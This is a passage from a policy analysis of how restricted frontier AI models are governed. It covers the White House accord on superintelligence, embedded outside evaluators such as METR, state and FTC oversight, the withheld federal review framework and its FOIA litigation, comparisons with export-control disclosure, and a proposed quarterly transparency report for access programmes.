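On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The missing signatures matter because customers reach many restricted models through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

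Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor will check them again. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and oversee the arrangement.

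The companies met officials on 3 December and set dates for most of this. CNA (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they would put the controls in place by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees meet by then.

Inside each company, the staff who run the safeguards must answer to a committee that can question them and order repairs. It is less clear whom the company itself answers to. Each company hires its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single method of testing. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal way to enforce it.

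The accord is also about whether models are safe, and has no rules on who may use them. An auditor might still examine vetting, since it helps keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, but would be looking for attackers the company had let in. Wrongly refusing an honest firm wouldn't count as a safety failure. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, such an audit would look for the 5 hostile users who got through and would have no reason to count the 498 honest people who were refused.

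If a developer is criticised for admitting an attacker but not for refusing a hospital, its staff have a reason to refuse doubtful applicants, which could make refusals more common. An auditor could balance this by also checking whether a sample of refusals followed the company's own rules.

### Embedded evaluators

Some outside reviewers now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. METR can examine that information and publish its conclusions.

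Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted text.

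Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, much as it has for customers. At the lowest level, evaluators work on a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, currently has this level of access and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has the highest level.

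METR comes closer to Bovens's description of a forum than an ordinary auditor whose report stays private does, because it can ask questions, judge the answers and cause public embarrassment. Its main weakness is that Anthropic chose it and could presumably end the arrangement, although expelling a critical evaluator would attract attention. Before the October announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

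METR's access excludes customer data, which is sensible because security firms send Anthropic details of their clients' weaknesses. But if application files count as customer data, METR can't examine why Anthropic rejected a particular hospital's application. It could still review the general vetting rules and ask staff how they apply them, and Anthropic could give evaluators anonymised files without exposing anyone's network.

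OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. If so, they are meant to check safeguards and do not directly help applicants refused by Daybreak.

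### State laws and federal investigators

State laws can make a promised audit mandatory. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois now requires safety audits, so developers there can't choose to skip them. It also reports that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. This addresses a different weakness of the accord, because it could make it harder for a company to hire a friendly but unqualified auditor.

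According to Crowell & Moring, both states' laws address safety, so neither gives a refused customer a right to an explanation or an appeal. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that would require risk management and independent evaluation. State law would also be a poor way to control the partner list or an export order, because states generally can't regulate how the federal government makes decisions.

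The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has more power than any of the new auditors. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents in its investigation of several AI companies. The investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. It could cover an access programme if, for instance, a developer advertised objective criteria but secretly favoured its business partners.

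FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also warned companies against using safety to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. A security vendor that believes a developer refused it access for commercial reasons could complain to him. But he would be free to ignore the complaint, and he also helps lead the administration's Super Intelligence Force, whose job includes keeping the United States ahead in AI.

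## What outsiders are able to learn

A security vendor that suspects an AI developer of favouring its own business partners needs evidence before it can usefully complain to the FTC or a court. The developer or the government holds most of that evidence. How much of it the vendor can get depends on the programme's transparency, meaning how much outsiders can see of its rules, decisions and results.

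Transparency covers five items, and a programme can publish one while hiding another:

- the rules, meaning who may apply, what they must show and how access ends;
- the participants, meaning the names of those who have access;
- individual decisions, meaning what the programme decided about one applicant and why;
- aggregate figures, such as the number of refusals in a year;
- results, meaning what tests of the model found and what approved users did with it.

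Outsiders need different information depending on their role. An applicant needs the rules and, if refused, the reasons, which nobody else has to see. A vendor that suspects favouritism needs the names of approved users, or at least figures about them. People who depend on the software that approved users are supposed to fix mostly need to know the results of that work.

### What the AI programmes publish

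| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak | The government's trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Mostly public | Mostly public | Withheld |
| Participants | Some names | Some names | Withheld |
| Individual decisions | Private | Private | Withheld |
| Aggregate figures | Approximate size of the earlier Glasswing programme | Targets for growth | None |
| Results | Counts of flaws, a public ledger, the company's own tests | Individual successes, the company's own tests | None |

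Anthropic and OpenAI are most open about their access rules. A small testing firm can read what evidence Anthropic wants for Red Team Access before applying, and OpenAI's help pages show which models each approval unlocks. The missing information is mostly about how the companies apply these rules to a particular applicant.

The published lists of partners are poor evidence for or against favouritism. Each company chose which partners to announce, and most were large and well known. A reader can't tell from the lists who else has access.

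Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it has refused. Anthropic must have some of the figures, since it tells applicants that demand is delaying Red Team decisions beyond its two-week target.

Anthropic is the more open of the two about results, which has already let an outsider check its work. The company's ledger and dashboard were both public, and without that Garrity could not have pointed out that they gave different totals for fixed flaws.

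### The unpublished framework

The government's column is nearly empty because the White House has kept its framework for reviewing new models private. Officials previewed it to selected companies in August. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that only a few people had seen it by September and that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations.

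Executive Order 14409 doesn't require officials to keep the framework secret or to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that it doesn't classify the framework. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* quotes a White House spokesperson who said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That statement explains why officials may keep such material private but gives no reason for doing so.

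On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, led the letter. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. According to ARI's copy of the letter, they wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security.

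One argument against keeping the framework secret is that it hurts competition. The largest developers know what the government will ask of them, while a small developer may not know whether the framework covers its model at all. This is the main objection in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The damage so far is probably limited, because few small companies build models that could pass the threshold, and the framework reportedly exempts some open models. But a company that hasn't seen the exemption can't plan around it, and investors may prefer a competitor that has seen it.

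Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the framework with bank regulation, in which outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison is a good one partly because bank regulation shows that rules can be published while individual decisions stay confidential. US regulators publish the capital rules that banks must meet, but not their examiners' rating of each bank.

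### The refusal in October

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed requests for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. Its page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), says officials had not disclosed which companies were participating or the framework's legal basis.

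The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, summarises the government's letter of 30 October and the index that came with it. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

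- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order from May, which the government cited as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and for Gold Eagle;
- 28 messages to AI developers, 46 pages in all, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which AI companies take part in Gold Eagle. The index has no entry for them, so officials may not have written any or may not have found them.

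The government gave several grounds for withholding the framework, some of which look stronger than others. The first is national security, an exemption that applies only to properly classified information. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the framework was not classified. Both accounts could be right, because US rules allow officials to classify a document after someone has requested it. It would still be odd if all seven pages were too sensitive to publish after officials had discussed them with a group of companies.

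A second ground is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects details companies report, such as signs of an attack or a flaw in a product. A procedure for reviewing AI models doesn't obviously fit that description.

The government also claimed an exemption for internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications. The exemption fits the May draft, which includes legal discussion. It fits a finished policy less well, though its protection for presidential communications can cover final documents.

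A judge could read the framework privately and order the release of the harmless parts. When Bot Mutiny reported the refusal on 6 November, it had found no ruling on the government's grounds for refusing, and there has been no public sign of the framework since.

### How a company becomes a trusted partner

Trusted partners get covered models before their competitors do. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. The government has published no criteria and no way to apply. It was also unclear in August whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The EU declined to comment and the UK didn't reply.

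The best clue is the government's reason for withholding the 28 messages. It said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. This suggests that a developer sends officials a list of customers, and the officials check the names and tell the developer which ones they have cleared.

If so, a company can't apply to the government directly. It has to be a developer's customer already, or be on the list of companies the developer wants to supply. This route favours banks and technology firms that already spend heavily on AI. A water utility that has never bought a model might not be on any developer's list, although one stated aim of choosing partners is to protect critical infrastructure.

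The messages are also evidence on whether the government approves customers. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports, in Greek, that a White House official told CNBC in July that the companies themselves decide when and how widely to release their models. That statement is hard to reconcile with 28 messages about partners cleared for access. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 preview, and the latest 17 September, about two months after the preview ended, so officials seem to have kept clearing partners for other models. The index doesn't show whether they ever rejected a name, or what would have happened if a developer had supplied a customer they hadn't cleared.

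### What other regimes publish

Export control rules are mostly public. The Commerce Control List is published, including its technical limits, so a supplier can work out whether it covers a chip. The main exception is the "is informed" letter, which can be confidential.

BIS also publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and people who can't receive certain exports without a licence, and it gives a brief reason in the Federal Register when it adds one. For its Validated End User programme, the export programme that most resembles an AI access tier, BIS publishes the name of each approved company, the items it may receive and the facilities where it may use them.

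Individual licences are private. Because applications contain details of customers, prices and products, the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from FOIA unless the Commerce Secretary decides that disclosure is in the national interest. Congressional committees can still request the applications. A law passed in August 2025 also requires BIS to send Congress a yearly report, mostly confidential, on licence applications involving certain restricted companies.

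The public gets summary statistics instead. BIS reports how many applications it received, approved and refused, and their average processing time. The British government publishes more about its own export licences. Its quarterly statistics include the median processing time, and its annual report counts how often officials relied on each legal criterion to refuse a licence.

The Select Agent Program publishes its rules and the list of pathogens they cover, but keeps the names of registered laboratories secret because a thief could use them to find anthrax. It doesn't routinely publish inspection reports, and journalists who have requested them have often received heavily redacted copies. The law lets officials withhold the parts that identify a laboratory or its pathogens if disclosure would endanger the public. Starting with the 2015 figures, the programme has published annual totals of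 inspections and of reported thefts, losses and releases. Residents can use these totals to see whether accidents are becoming more common nationally, but they can't find out whether a nearby laboratory passed its last inspection.

Microsoft, a private company with no duty to tell anyone, publishes the names of its MAPP partners.

These regimes differ in whether they disclose names, but they generally publish their rules and keep individual files private, and those run by governments usually report totals. The White House framework is unusual because officials have withheld even the rules.

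### The argument for secrecy

Officials haven't set out a full public defence of this secrecy. The case for it would probably have three premises:

1. Published thresholds help people evade the rules.
2. Lists of participants show attackers whom to target.
3. Details of the benchmarks reveal how intelligence agencies work.

The chip rules provide good evidence for the first premise. After BIS published its limits in October 2022, Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed just below them. BIS had to tighten the rules a year later. An AI developer could similarly train a model to score just under the government's threshold.

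How much this matters depends on what the developer changes. If the developer makes the model worse at hacking, the threshold has worked. The danger is a model that does badly on the test but well against a real network, and a developer could produce one far more easily if it knew the tasks as well as the passing score. This is a reason to hide the test and perhaps the exact threshold, but not who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a developer can object. For example, knowing that the NSA has 20 days to reply wouldn't help anyone get a dangerous model past the review.

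Naming participants can make them targets, because an attacker who knows which companies have an unusually capable model can try to steal their passwords or bribe their staff. But the group that gained access to Mythos Preview reportedly did so through an Anthropic contractor, which wouldn't have appeared on a list of Glasswing members. Large banks and security companies are already targets, and several have let developers announce that they have access. The risk is greater for a small open-source team with nobody monitoring its accounts.

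The risk also shrinks with time. In October the government was still withholding messages from June, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone in July. Stealing an account at one of the 20 preview partners would no longer give anyone early access to that model. The same companies may be on later lists, which is a reason for some delay in disclosure, but waiting six months or a year would remove most of the risk.

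The government also said that the names came from confidential customer lists. This reason is commercial and would apply even without any risk of attack, since a developer may not want its competitors to know which banks it supplies. Publishing the number of partners in each industry would protect that interest and still show whether they included any hospitals or utilities.

The third premise is the most convincing. The NSA's benchmark may include unfixed flaws, or techniques the agency uses against foreign governments. Publishing the tasks could help attackers and deprive the agency of a source of intelligence.

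This covers the contents of the test and some of the results. A detailed score for each technique could show a foreign government which methods the NSA considers important. A general finding reveals much less. When AISI reports that a model completed 22 of 32 steps, readers learn roughly how capable the model is, but not how to carry out the attack.

American officials may have taken a stricter view. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The report comes from an investors' website and needs better confirmation. If it is right, the public has lost some of the few federal test results it could read, including ones unrelated to the NSA's benchmark.

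Files on individual decisions can contain all three kinds of sensitive information, as well as an applicant's private details, so there is a strong case for keeping them confidential. A programme can still tell an applicant why it was approved or refused. There is little reason to hide aggregate figures, such as the number of firms that applied last quarter, because they reveal no threshold, name or test.

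### A minimum report

An access programme could publish a short report every three months, with these figures for each tier:

- applications, counted separately for individuals and organisations;
- approvals;
- refusals, sorted by reason;
- withdrawals, sorted into misuse, administrative lapses and the programme's own mistakes;
- the median time to a decision, and the time within which it decided 90% of applications;
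- the number of refused applicants who later got in.

Anthropic could sort its refusals under the five reasons it already publishes. OpenAI's figures on withdrawals would show how many people lost Blue access when it corrected its verification problem.

In the invented programme with 10,000 applicants, the report would show about 9,457 approvals and 543 refusals, but not that 498 of the refused applicants were honest, because the programme's staff wouldn't know that. If 300 of the refused applicants were approved a week later with better documents, though, the first check was probably refusing many people over paperwork. The report includes the 90% figure because a median can hide long delays. A programme that decided most cases in two days could still leave a fifth of its applicants waiting for three months.

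Small numbers need more care. If a tier has 20 members and the report shows one refusal of a foreign-owned telecommunications company, people in the industry may guess which one. The programme could give ranges, combine several quarters or withhold the figures until the model is on general release. Statistical agencies handle small groups similarly. Misuse figures might also give attackers a rough idea of how often monitoring catches people, so a programme could reasonably combine that category with others when the numbers are low.

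The government could report how many names developers submitted as trusted partners, how many of those names officials cleared, and how many they rejected, with general reasons. Outsiders could also use these figures to test the government's claim that companies make their own release decisions. The claim would be fairly credible if officials had never rejected a name, and much less credible if they had rejected a third of them.

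The coalition wants the framework's rules. Protect Democracy wants those too, along with the partners' names, the terms for Gold Eagle and the legal authority for both schemes. These documents would show what officials may do, and publishing the legal authority would not reveal any test. Neither group is mainly asking for figures on applications and refusals, which would show how officials use their power.

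A FOIA request may not get those figures. The law entitles people to records that already exist, and an agency that has never counted its refusals doesn't have to start because someone asks. FOIA also doesn't apply to private companies. Getting regular figures from the government would therefore take an instruction from the President or a law from Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic can publish figures for their lower tiers whenever they like, and readers could check Anthropic's against the two-day target it has set for Defense Access.
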